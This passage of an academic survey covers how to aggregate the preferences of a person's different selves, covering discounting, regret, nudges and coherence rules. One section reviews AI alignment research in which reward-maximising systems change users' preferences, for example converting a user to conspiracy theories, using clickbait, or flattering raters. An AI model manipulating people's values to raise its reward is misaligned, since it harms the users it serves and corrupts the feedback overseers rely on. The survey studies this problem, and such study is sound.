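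In another example, ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. One rescuer is certain that the miners are in shaft A and the other is certain that they are in shaft B, so both think that blocking one of the shafts is better than blocking neither. If the two rescuers' beliefs get equal weight, blocking either shaft has an expected 5 survivors and blocking neither has 9. It would be strange to reject the safest plan because both rescuers think there is a better one, when they disagree about which one it is.

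In the cinema case, no single belief would make both selves want to go. If p is the chance of a biopic, the weekday self expects 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5, which is positive only if p is more than 5/8. The weekend self expects 3 − 8p, which is positive only if p is less than 3/8. Whatever the true odds are, at least one of them would prefer to stay at home if she knew them. They agree to go only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds, which is a good reason not to rely on their agreement.

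But different reasons alone don't make an agreement spurious. Aneri might want the conservation job now for its independence and want it later for its short hours, while both versions of her agree about what the job involves. Every weighted average of their utilities would then preserve their shared preference for the job. People who treat utilities as a summary of preferences would also reject the reply, since they don't think beliefs and utilities are the reasons behind a preference.

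*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) draws on Mongin's diagnosis and weakens the unanimity condition. Peitler and Schlag list other rules that weaken this condition, and one that weakens the axioms of rationality instead. One could, for example, require the aggregate to follow unanimous preferences only where everyone agrees about the probabilities. The woman could then stay at home, but she would still need to decide what to believe about the film.

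### Pettigrew's remedy

Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution uses only the person's present beliefs, so it doesn't have to pool the beliefs of her different selves. He argues that their beliefs all aim at the truth, so no other self can complain if the present one takes account of everything she knows. Utilities have no such shared aim, so a self whose values she ignored would have a complaint.

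This argument is more convincing for versions at different times than for versions in different moods. The woman may learn nothing between Friday morning and Friday night, yet the chance she gives to a biopic falls from 75% to 25%. Using her present beliefs would make what she thinks is true depend on the time of day. She would do better to work out why her beliefs changed, since people often think that what they want is likely.

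His requirement that states include everything any self cares about matters here because a self's utility for a vaguely described outcome already reflects her beliefs. The weekday self gives "seeing *Washington*" a utility of 1 only because she expects a biopic. A full description removes those beliefs from the utilities, so the present self's beliefs can replace them. The woman should then stay at home whatever she now believes, unless one of her selves cares about the length of the film. With the numbers above, remembering that detail would mean she should go to the cinema.

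Pettigrew thinks verdicts can also flip when we combine the preferences of temporal selves, as they did for the man deciding whether to adopt Sophie. If his selves now, in five years and in ten years have equal weights, adopting scores 2 when the states leave out Sophie's temperament and 0 when they include it. Not adopting scores 1 in both cases.

But the second calculation assumes that his later beliefs will be no guide to the truth. It gives a one-in-three chance that in ten years he will be certain about Sophie's temperament and wrong. Someone who expected to learn from reliable evidence would give that no chance. If his present probabilities match what he expects to learn, adoption scores 2 on both descriptions and the flip disappears. There is also no flip whenever the weights are fixed and each later self's values depend only on the evidence available to that self. Flips are therefore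 a greater danger when moods distort a person's beliefs than when a person simply learns more with age.

### Different degrees of patience

A *discount factor* is the number by which someone multiplies a utility for each period she has to wait for it. With a factor of 0.8, a utility of 10 is worth 8 now if it comes in one period and 6.4 if it comes in two. Since the factor is the same for every period, her ranking of two rewards doesn't change if both are postponed equally. Someone with *present bias* prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but prefers the larger one when both are further away.

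Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show how averaging the preferences of members who have no present bias can produce a preference that does. Their example is a household of two, but they also apply the result to different motives within one person. Suppose a person has an impatient self with a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient self with a discount factor of 0.8.

| | 10 now | 15 next period | 10 next period | 15 the period after |
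|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient self | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patient self | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Sum | 20 | 19.5 | 13 | 13.35 |

The impatient self always prefers a reward of 10 to a reward of 15 one period later, while the patient self always prefers to wait. Adding the two selves' discounted values gives 20 for taking 10 now and 19.5 for waiting for 15. When both rewards are one period further away, the totals are 13 for the 10 and 13.35 for the 15. So a person who chooses the higher total will plan today to wait next period, but will take the 10 when the time comes, although neither self has changed her mind. Averaging the values instead of adding them leads to the same choices.

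The impatient self's utilities shrink faster, so the patient self has more influence over distant choices. The sum has a discount factor of 1.3/2 = 0.65 between now and next period, and 0.89/1.3 ≈ 0.68 between next period and the one after. The factor approaches 0.8 in the long run. Waiting is worthwhile only when the factor is more than 10/15, or about 0.67.

If many selves have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight on utility t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is the standard *hyperbolic* discount function, which psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive people. An economist who fits one set of preferences to a varied population may therefore find present bias even if every member is consistent over time.

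Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, extended the result to members whose impatience already falls with delay, such as hyperbolic discounters. If members have different discount functions and can be ranked by how quickly their impatience falls, impatience under the average of those functions always falls faster than it does for the member whose impatience falls most slowly.

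The long-run result is different for hyperbolic discounters. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the discount functions 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + 3t). For very distant rewards, their average behaves like 1/(1 + 1.5t), where 1.5 is the harmonic mean of 1 and 3. The less patient function keeps some influence no matter how distant the reward is, whereas an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 eventually has almost none when averaged with one with a factor of 0.8.

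### Consistency and dictatorship

Jackson and Yariv also prove that replacing the average with some other formula, such as the utility of the worst-off member, doesn't solve the problem. They consider smooth rules that give each stream of consumption a single score. They require a rule to satisfy unanimity and to be time-consistent, which for them means mainly that postponing two streams equally never changes their ranking. If the members have different discount factors, any rule that meets both requirements follows one member's preferences.

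The reason is easy to see for a weighted sum of two selves who get the same utility from each period's consumption. The total weight on period t is

D(t) = w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the discount factors. If the aggregate has a constant discount factor, D(1)/D(0) must equal D(2)/D(1), and therefore D(0)D(2) − D(1)² must be zero. But multiplying out the terms gives

D(0)D(2) − D(1)² = w₁w₂(δ₁ − δ₂)²

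This is zero only if the selves are equally patient or one of them has no weight. In the example it is 2 × 0.89 − 1.3² = 0.09. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that it leads to cycles unless the choice of consumption streams is severely restricted.

They also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the experiment didn't test whether anyone abandoned a plan. The planners made each choice only once, for example between 105 now and 160 next period, and between 105 next period and 160 the period after. To test consistency, the researchers would have needed to ask them again after a period had passed.

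Millner and Heal think Jackson and Yariv's theorem runs together three different properties:

- *Stationarity*: at any one date, postponing two streams equally doesn't change their ranking.
- *Time invariance*: the agent ranks future streams in the same way at every date.
- *Time consistency*: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A weighted sum of the utilities of selves with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. But it can be time-consistent if the weights change over time.

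### Weights that depend on the past

To keep to her plan, the agent must multiply each self's weight by that self's discount factor after each period. In the example, both selves start with a weight of 1, and next period their weights are 0.5 and 0.8. Taking 10 at that point scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and waiting for 15 scores 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35. She compared these same totals when she made the plan, so she keeps to it.

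In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) reaches the same formula while studying artificial agents with several objectives. Pitis illustrates the problem with someone who must either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
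|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the weights go back to 1 each morning, tomorrow's calculation is the same as today's, so the person plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans. If the weights don't go back to 1, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing for another day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she starts work as planned.

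Pitis calls such weights history-dependent, because the agent must keep track of what has already happened. To do this, it needs only one extra number for each objective. The formula fixes the ratio between the weights but not their size, so it doesn't determine the aggregate's own discount factor. The agent could make the weights add up to 1 each day or give the aggregate the highest of the individual discount factors. Pitis treats the choice as an open ethical question.

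A more serious drawback is that the arrangement avoids making one objective a dictator only by letting the first day's weights govern every later day. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work, even if the person then badly wants a holiday. Pitis concludes that nobody should plan a long future by consistency alone, since people would be stuck with their ancestors' preferences.

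Pitis's compromise, *historical discounting*, gradually reduces the influence of old weights. Each day the agent mixes the weights she has carried forward with a new set reflecting her current preferences. Over the first ten days of a numerical example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play.

| Share given to carried-forward weights | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
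| 0% | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 90% | Play for a day, work for 14, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 100% | Play for a day, then always work | 3.200 |

If the first day's self has a 90% share, she gets 97% of the best value she could have had, and later selves still get their days off. The compromise works well here because discounting makes the distant future matter little to her. She would lose more if she cared about the distant future almost as much as the present.

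Whether fixed or changing weights are fairer may depend on whether the selves exist together or one after another. Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who returned after ten years and gave both twins the same weights as before would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair. Changing the weights avoids this, because it amounts to keeping fixed weights on the twins' whole lives, including what Ada has already enjoyed.

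A person's patient and impatient motives are like the twins because both are present throughout. Temporal selves are more like generations, which replace one another. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights in practice, because earlier and later generations have no say in its decisions. Similarly, the self who is supposed to start work may see no reason to accept weights that an earlier self chose.

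### Conflict over the past

If all of a person's selves have the same constant discount factor, none of these reversals arise, but Peitler and Schlag show that the selves can still disagree about the past. Economists usually assume that such a person has no internal conflict, and measure her welfare by the utility of her first self.

| | Utility in period 1 | Utility in period 2 | Total for self 1 | Total for self 2 |
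|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 | 4 |
| Plan B | 6 | 12 | 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12 | 12 |

Self 1 is indifferent between plans A and B. Self 2, who is assumed to care only about the present and the future, wishes self 1 had chosen B. The strong unanimity condition therefore ranks B above A. Self 1's utility ranks them equally, so it can't measure what is good for the whole person. The long-run criterion, which economists often use to judge the welfare of people with present bias, fails in the same way for this person because it gives the same ranking as self 1's utility.

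The selves would agree completely only if self 2 valued period 1's pleasures twice as much as her own. In a longer life, each self would have to value past pleasures more than present ones, and older pleasures more than recent ones. Peitler and Schlag reasonably find this implausible.

If later selves don't care about the past, Peitler and Schlag's zero-one rule favours rising consumption. With three selves, a discount factor of 0.5 and utility proportional to consumption, the rule gives the three periods weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The weights rise because only self 1 cares about the first period, while all three selves care about the third, though selves 1 and 2 discount it.

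These weights depend heavily on the selves' attitudes to the past. If each later self instead halved the value of past pleasures for each period that had passed, and the scales stayed the same, the weights would be 1.75, 2 and 1.75, and the middle of life would count most. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether indifference to the past is realistic. Choices provide little evidence either way, because nobody can change what she has already consumed. Someone who treasures her memories can make the same choices about the future as someone who never thinks about them.

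## Choices that decide which future selves will exist

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems both assume a fixed list of versions whose preferences are to be combined. A man deciding whether to marry has no such list. His later self will be a husband if he marries and a bachelor if he doesn't. These are choice-dependent selves, so his decision determines which of them will exist to judge it.

Even for the unanimity condition, it becomes unclear whose preferences count. Suppose the husband would be glad he had married and the bachelor would be glad he had stayed single. If only the selves who come to exist count, each choice has unanimous support once he has made it. If both possible selves count whatever he does, the condition includes the preferences of someone who will never exist.

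In Bykvist's marriage example, each self instead prefers the life he isn't leading. The numbers here are invented and on a common scale.

| | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Married self | 3 | 6 |
| Single self | 6 | 3 |

Whichever life the man chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other. He will rate the life he has at 3 and the other at 6. If each self rates only his own life, marriage and single life tie at 3. An equal average of both selves' ratings also gives a tie, at 4.5. Unequal weights break the tie, but giving the married self more weight lowers the score for marriage. With a weight of w on the married self and 1 − w on the single self, marriage scores 6 − 3w and single life scores 3 + 3w.

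Such cases can arise without the tie. In Bykvist's own numbers, a positive rating means that a self favours a life, a negative rating that he dislikes it, and zero that he is indifferent. One self rates his own life at −2 and the alternative at 0, while the other rates his own life at 6 and the alternative at 8. Both prefer the alternative, but only the first dislikes the life he has.

### Bykvist's inconsistency argument

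Many philosophers and economists think that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. Bykvist argues that this view leads to a contradiction when her attitudes depend on which life she leads. The argument, to which he returned in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010), has two premises:

- *World-Bound Well-Being*: a life is good for someone if, and only if, she would favour it while leading it.
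- *Dominance*: if someone would prefer life A to life B whichever of them she led, A is better for her than B.

Dominance doesn't apply to the marriage case because the man's preference reverses. The problem arises when a person's preference stays the same but their attitude to both lives changes.

| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| The self who leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| The self who leads life B | 8 | 6 |

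By World-Bound Well-Being, life B is good for her and life A isn't, since she would be indifferent to A. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so A isn't better than B. But both selves prefer A to B, so A is better by Dominance. The argument uses only the order of the numbers in each row and whether they are positive, so it doesn't need a common scale.

Full information won't always remove the conflict, because the ideals of a person's different selves can still conflict when each is fully informed. One could define her ideal desires as those that match what is objectively desirable, but then her desires would no longer determine what is good for her. Another reply is that lives are good or bad only relative to a particular self's attitudes. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't settle which life is better for her.

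A person choosing between two lives could also rely on the preferences she will actually have. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life she leads. On this proposal, whichever life she chooses is the better one for her, so she would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what to choose.

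Economists are more likely to give up World-Bound Well-Being and keep only comparisons. Suppose the self who leads one life rates both lives at −20, and the self who leads the other rates both at 20. Each self is indifferent between the lives, so a theory based only on comparisons implies that they are equally good, although she would hate one and love the other. Dominance can also produce a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, the self who leads life A ranks three lives C, A, B, the self who leads B ranks them A, B, C, and the self who leads C ranks them B, C, A. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The same three rankings caused the retiring man's problem.

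Averaging the ratings of every possible self removes the contradiction, but it lets selves from unrelated lives affect the result. If two selves both rate life A at 0 and life B at 20, B seems clearly better. But if a third possible self, who would lead some other life, rates A at 50 and B at 5, A has the higher average, 16.7 to 15. Bykvist sees no reason why that third self's ratings should affect the comparison between A and B.

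One could also subtract a penalty for regret from each self's rating of her own life. The penalty is the gap between that rating and her rating of the best alternative. Someone who rates her life at 20 but can imagine one she would rate at 100 then scores 20 − 80 = −60, so a life she loves counts as bad. Bykvist thinks the penalty is also redundant, because her rating of her life as a whole already reflects how the regret feels.

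His own solution is to reject Dominance and compare each self's rating of the life she leads, which makes B better than A by 6 to 0 in the table. One of Pettigrew's examples makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then serves the chocolate. After either pill you would rather have chocolate, but the sorbet menu is obviously the better choice.

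Unlike the argument against Dominance, Bykvist's solution often requires comparing how strongly different selves favour their lives. He replies that people make such comparisons all the time, and that even without them his rule can rank a life someone would favour above one she would dislike. The rule also assumes that her attitudes don't change within any one life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers someone who preferred his adventurous youth when he was young and prefers his quiet old age now that he is old. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against applying what Bykvist calls "diagonalism" to such cases, and tries to explain why it seems plausible. The name refers to the diagonal of a table like the ones above, where each self rates its own situation.

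### "I'll be glad I did it"

In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would disappoint her and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. The philosophers Hare and Hedden call such choices *self-frustrating*.

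Deborah's choice is the opposite kind, which they call *self-reinforcing*. She wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk, and she now much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably be glad she did, because she will love that child too much to exchange it for the different child she would have had later.

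Most people would think this a terrible reason to conceive now. Yet someone who goes running because she will be glad she did seems to be reasoning well. Elizabeth Harman accepts this kind of reasoning in the case of the run, but uses cases like Deborah's to show that it isn't reliable in general. Pettigrew thinks it is a mistake in both cases. The table applies his Aggregate Utility Solution to Cheragh and Deborah, with invented numbers.

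| | Cheragh writes | Cheragh doesn't write | Deborah conceives now | Deborah waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Later self, if she writes or conceives now | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Later self, if she doesn't write or waits | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Equal average of her present self and the later self that results | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Deborah's later self rates her own child at 9 whether she conceives now or waits, so her present self breaks the tie, and waiting wins as long as the present self has any weight. This result depends on the later ratings being equal. If caring for an ill child would strengthen her attachment so much that she would rate that life above 15, an equal average would favor conceiving now. Pettigrew's calculation also considers only what is good for the parent, and people who think Deborah's reasoning is terrible may be thinking mainly of the child.

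The inference also rests on the wrong comparison between future selves. Suppose a reader is indifferent between a bleak novel and a frothy one. If she reads the bleak one, it will lower her spirits, and she will rate having read it at 3 and the frothy one at 2. If she reads the frothy one, she will rate it at 8 and the bleak one at 5. She will be glad of either choice, but her gladness doesn't reflect the difference between ending up with a rating of 8 and ending up with a rating of 3. To justify the run, the person choosing between it and the film would have to compare how she will rate running if she runs with how she will rate the film if she stays in and watches it. She would also have to consider what she wants now.

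For the same reason, Pettigrew thinks self-frustrating choices pose no special problem. Cheragh's regrets depend on how her later selves rate the lives they didn't get, and the average doesn't include those ratings. She should write the novel if her present self has more than two fifths of the weight.

Decision theorists often require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that after making it, the person will not conclude that she should have chosen something else. Pettigrew denies that his rule violates this requirement. Cheragh may wish she had never written the book and still believe that, given the preferences of all her selves, writing it was the right decision.

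### Making selves who are easily pleased

If the later self's satisfaction counts in favour of an option, people can raise its score by changing that self. Suppose the man in the marriage case could take a course that lowers his expectations, so that his married self would rate the same marriage at 7 instead of 3. If each self rates his own life, marriage now scores 7 and single life 3. The marriage itself is no better, and the man who has to decide may find the course repellent.

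Pettigrew's rule gives the present self some protection. Suppose Aneri now rates police work at 2 and conservation at 6, and her rating of conservation would stay at 6 if she chose it. If her later police self rates police work at k, she should join the police when that self's weight is more than

(6 − 2) / (k − 2)

The later self needs more than half the weight if k is 10, more than a quarter if k is 18, and more than a tenth if k is 42. So however small a fixed weight is, a sufficiently enthusiastic later self can outweigh Aneri's present objections.

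Pettigrew would give a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. He expects this to offset the more extreme ratings, but it does so only if the weight at least halves each time k − 2 doubles. Otherwise, a large enough change in her values will still decide the choice. The result also depends on where zero is set on the police self's scale.

A rule that ignored every gain from changed values would be too strict, because it would exclude gains from changes the person already wants. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values only serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends more time with her, and he would then enjoy more of his life.

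People can also raise an average by changing how many selves there are. Suppose someone can have ten more years that she would rate at 8 each, or the same ten years followed by another ten at 6. If her yearly selves count equally, the average is 8 for the shorter life and 7 for the longer one, so maximizing it would mean giving up ten good years. Adding the ratings instead gives 80 and 140, which seems a better ranking, but it would also rank a hundred years at 1 each above ten years at 8. In population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist, average and total utilitarianism respectively face these same two objections. Pettigrew's weights always add up to 1, so his rule is a kind of average. He considers only cases in which every possible life contains the same number of selves. He admits that when the numbers differ, making the weights add up to 1 may be implausible for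 the same reason as average utilitarianism.

### Nudges that win approval by changing values

Governments can change people's values too. A *nudge*, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu, changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options available. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge afterwards that it had made them better off. They meant a judgement based on all the relevant evidence and free from errors of reasoning.

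Sunstein and L. A. Paul later found a weakness in this test, as Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But he approves only because the nudge changed what he values. A government that relies on this test is applying "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning on his behalf.

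Requiring the person's approval both before and after the choice doesn't solve the problem either. Pettigrew shows this with an example in which becoming a parent would lower a man's opinion of his life in general.

| | Childless | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| Afterwards, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Afterwards, if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |

Both before and after he adopts, he prefers being a parent, so the nudge passes the stricter test. But it moves him from a life he would rate at 120 to one he would rate at 12. This is again a counterexample to Dominance, but here a government makes the choice.

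Pettigrew would still assess the nudge at both times, but each time he would ask whether it leads to the option with the higher weighted average over all the man's selves. Suppose the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight. Before the decision, being a parent scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate.

The same test is much easier to pass in the case of the man who doesn't want a child. Pettigrew supposes that he now rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, and that as a father he would rate parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 and childlessness scores 12. Parenthood also scores higher after he adopts, so Pettigrew calls the nudge legitimate, although a nudge of this kind was his counterexample to Thaler and Sunstein. With these ratings, the nudge would fail the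 new test only if the man gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. People who thought the original objection decisive will probably think the new test has the same fault.

The government must also find out what weights people use. Pettigrew suggests it could infer these weights from what people say, what they have chosen before and what similar people do. Many people have never settled on weights. For them, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. Asking whether people endorse their new aims on reflection doesn't prevent this, since the happy father endorses his.

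### Systems that can change the preferences they serve

AI researchers met the same difficulty when considering systems that interact with people for a long time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system moves between states and earns a reward for each action. In the adapted version, the reward depends on the person's current cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state.

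Their simplest example is a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob gives this a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives it 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

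Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and one irreversible change between them. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, any system that maximises these running ratings and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change. This is because the gain recurs at every step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing the person. Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and only a system with a longer horizon will account for the user's later loss of trust.

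They compared eight ways to decide whose ratings the system should maximise, and found a serious flaw in each.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The self at the end | Ignores objections from every earlier self |
| Initial | The self at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would have existed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
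| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The self at each moment, one step at a time | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

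Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time rule to recommender systems that learn from clicks. They compare the final rule to the standard training of chatbots on people's judgements, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them.

The initial rule still leaves reasons to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves only his initial self will push him to become a poet and keep him one.

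ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, gives every possible self a veto. In Bob's case that leaves only inaction, since his natural self objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories. But the rule can also be too permissive. All the selves of Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefer parenthood to childlessness, so a system following ParetoUD could steer him into adopting, after which he would rate his life at 12. The rule uses only each self's comparison of the two lives by its own standards, so it doesn't account for the sharp drop in his ratings of both.

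Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD for its caution. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They sketch a system that maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to constraints. One caps the conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how much she would object to the whole course of events, given her final preferences. On its own, the second constraint would let the system convert Bob, because the converted Bob has no objection. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, and preventing a conversion like his would depend mostly on these.

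An assistant can also affect which selves come to exist without trying to please anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. Because the estimate is based partly on the past, an influential assistant pulls its user back towards values she used to hold. Meanwhile the values that would suit her social environment keep changing. For one user and a steady change, the number of steps by which she lags behind is

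(α + λ) / (λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its estimate and w is how fast the user learns from her environment. With the paper's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence she would be 20 steps behind, and with an influence of 0.5 she would be 120 behind. The assistant's estimate stays 10 steps behind her own values in every case, so nothing warns her that its influence has grown.

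Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as values change, and that no fixed level of influence avoids the harm of lagging behind. These conclusions follow largely from their modelling assumptions that the environment always determines the best values to have and that people left alone move towards them. If a society's values were getting worse, the lag would protect the user.

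## Keeping or repairing what is consistent: coherence-maximising rules

The rules described so far count or add up what every version wants. Another approach tries to remove the contradictions. People call the result "coherent", but use the word for three different aims. Some rules keep only the preferences that nothing contradicts and leave everything else unranked. Others select the consistent ordering that best fits what the agent has said and done. Others start from the preferences the agent wants to have and revise the rest to match.

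For the man nearing retirement, the result depends on the choice of aim. He ranks the city (A), the coast (B) and his daughter's town (C) in the order A, B, C in four contexts, B, C, A in three and C, A, B in two, so the majorities cycle. If he keeps only uncontradicted preferences, he has none left. The consistent ordering closest to his nine rankings puts the city first. Revision could produce any ordering, because it depends on things the rankings don't contain, such as whether he wishes he cared more about living near his daughter.

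### Keeping what nothing contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel wanted to judge policies by people's own choices, even when those choices vary with the date, the default option or how the information is presented. In their terms, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and in every context that counts. Analysts may have reasons to exclude some contexts beforehand.

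In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. She has chosen each option over the other, so their relation doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel think this is right. One could argue that taking nothing is best for her on the long menu because she chose it, or that the jam is best because she chose it when the decision was easier, and we can't tell from her choices which argument is better.

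The relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose x over y, y over z and z over x, and then had to choose from all three. The presence of x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for longer cycles.

This approach assumes that the analyst knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. Suppose she chooses x over y, y over z and z over x when offered two options at a time, but chooses x when offered all three. Because she chooses x when z is also available, z is not unambiguously better than x. This breaks the cycle and leaves x as the best of the three. An analyst who knew only the pairwise choices would still find a cycle.

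If each context has its own consistent utility function, and any menu could come up in any context, a person unambiguously chooses x over y exactly when all her versions strictly prefer x. This relation is the unanimity condition, so it needs no weights or common scale, and listing the same version twice doesn't change it. If the person chose an option from a menu in a context that counts, the relation never ranks another option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this property ranks only some of the pairs that theirs does.

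The relation ranks fewer pairs as conflict grows. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to people whose valuations shift after they see an irrelevant number. Suppose a shopper would pay up to £8 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to £20 after a high one. Buying is unambiguously better below £8, and not buying is above £20, but between those prices the relation ranks neither option above the other. If the two limits were £13 and £14, the relation would be almost as informative as a single valuation.

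A random mistake removes a comparison just as a real conflict does, because one contrary choice is enough. Suppose someone prefers x to y but picks y by mistake one time in ten, which is within the range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in the kidney study. The chance that she has never picked y after n choices is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% after five choices, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. Collecting more reports therefore makes this relation less complete, although it would make an average more accurate.

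### Testing preferences against third options

Nishimura (2018, *The transitive core*) starts from choices between two options at a time and checks each preference against every other option. A preference for x over y conflicts with a third option z if z is at least as good as x but worse than y, or better than x but no better than y. The transitive core consists of the preferences that do not conflict with any third option.

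Suppose someone choosing among five options, numbered 1 to 5, prefers the higher number in every pair, except that she prefers 1 to 5. All ten of her preferences belong to some cycle, so a rule that deleted every preference in a cycle would leave nothing. The transitive core keeps her preferences for 4 over 3, 3 over 2 and 4 over 2, and drops the other seven, which all involve 1 or 5. Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only method that satisfies a set of six conditions. One of these forbids inferring a preference that the person's choices didn't reveal, and another requires accepting any revealed preference that is not part of a cycle.

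Comparisons with a third option can also reveal a preference that direct choices hide. Suppose someone can't notice differences in utility of 1 or less. Two flats worth 5.6 and 5 to her seem equally good, so she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, choosing neither unambiguously. But a third flat worth 4.3 seems as good as the second and noticeably worse than the first, so the core ranks the first above the second. Nishimura shows that if the options vary continuously and over a wide enough range, the core recovers her whole utility ordering.

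In other cases the core requires unanimity. Nishimura considers a group whose members agree about utilities but not about probabilities. The group counts one option as at least as good as another whenever at least one member's beliefs support that ranking. This rule often produces cycles, which the core removes by keeping only the comparisons that every member's beliefs support.

The core keeps none of the retiring man's three majority preferences, since each conflicts with the remaining option. Nishimura treats someone who chooses x on some occasions and y on others as indifferent between them. So the man counts as indifferent among all three places, and the core ranks them as equally good. That seems wrong for him, because he has strong and opposed preferences, whereas an indifferent person loses nothing by tossing a coin.

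### How much guidance is left

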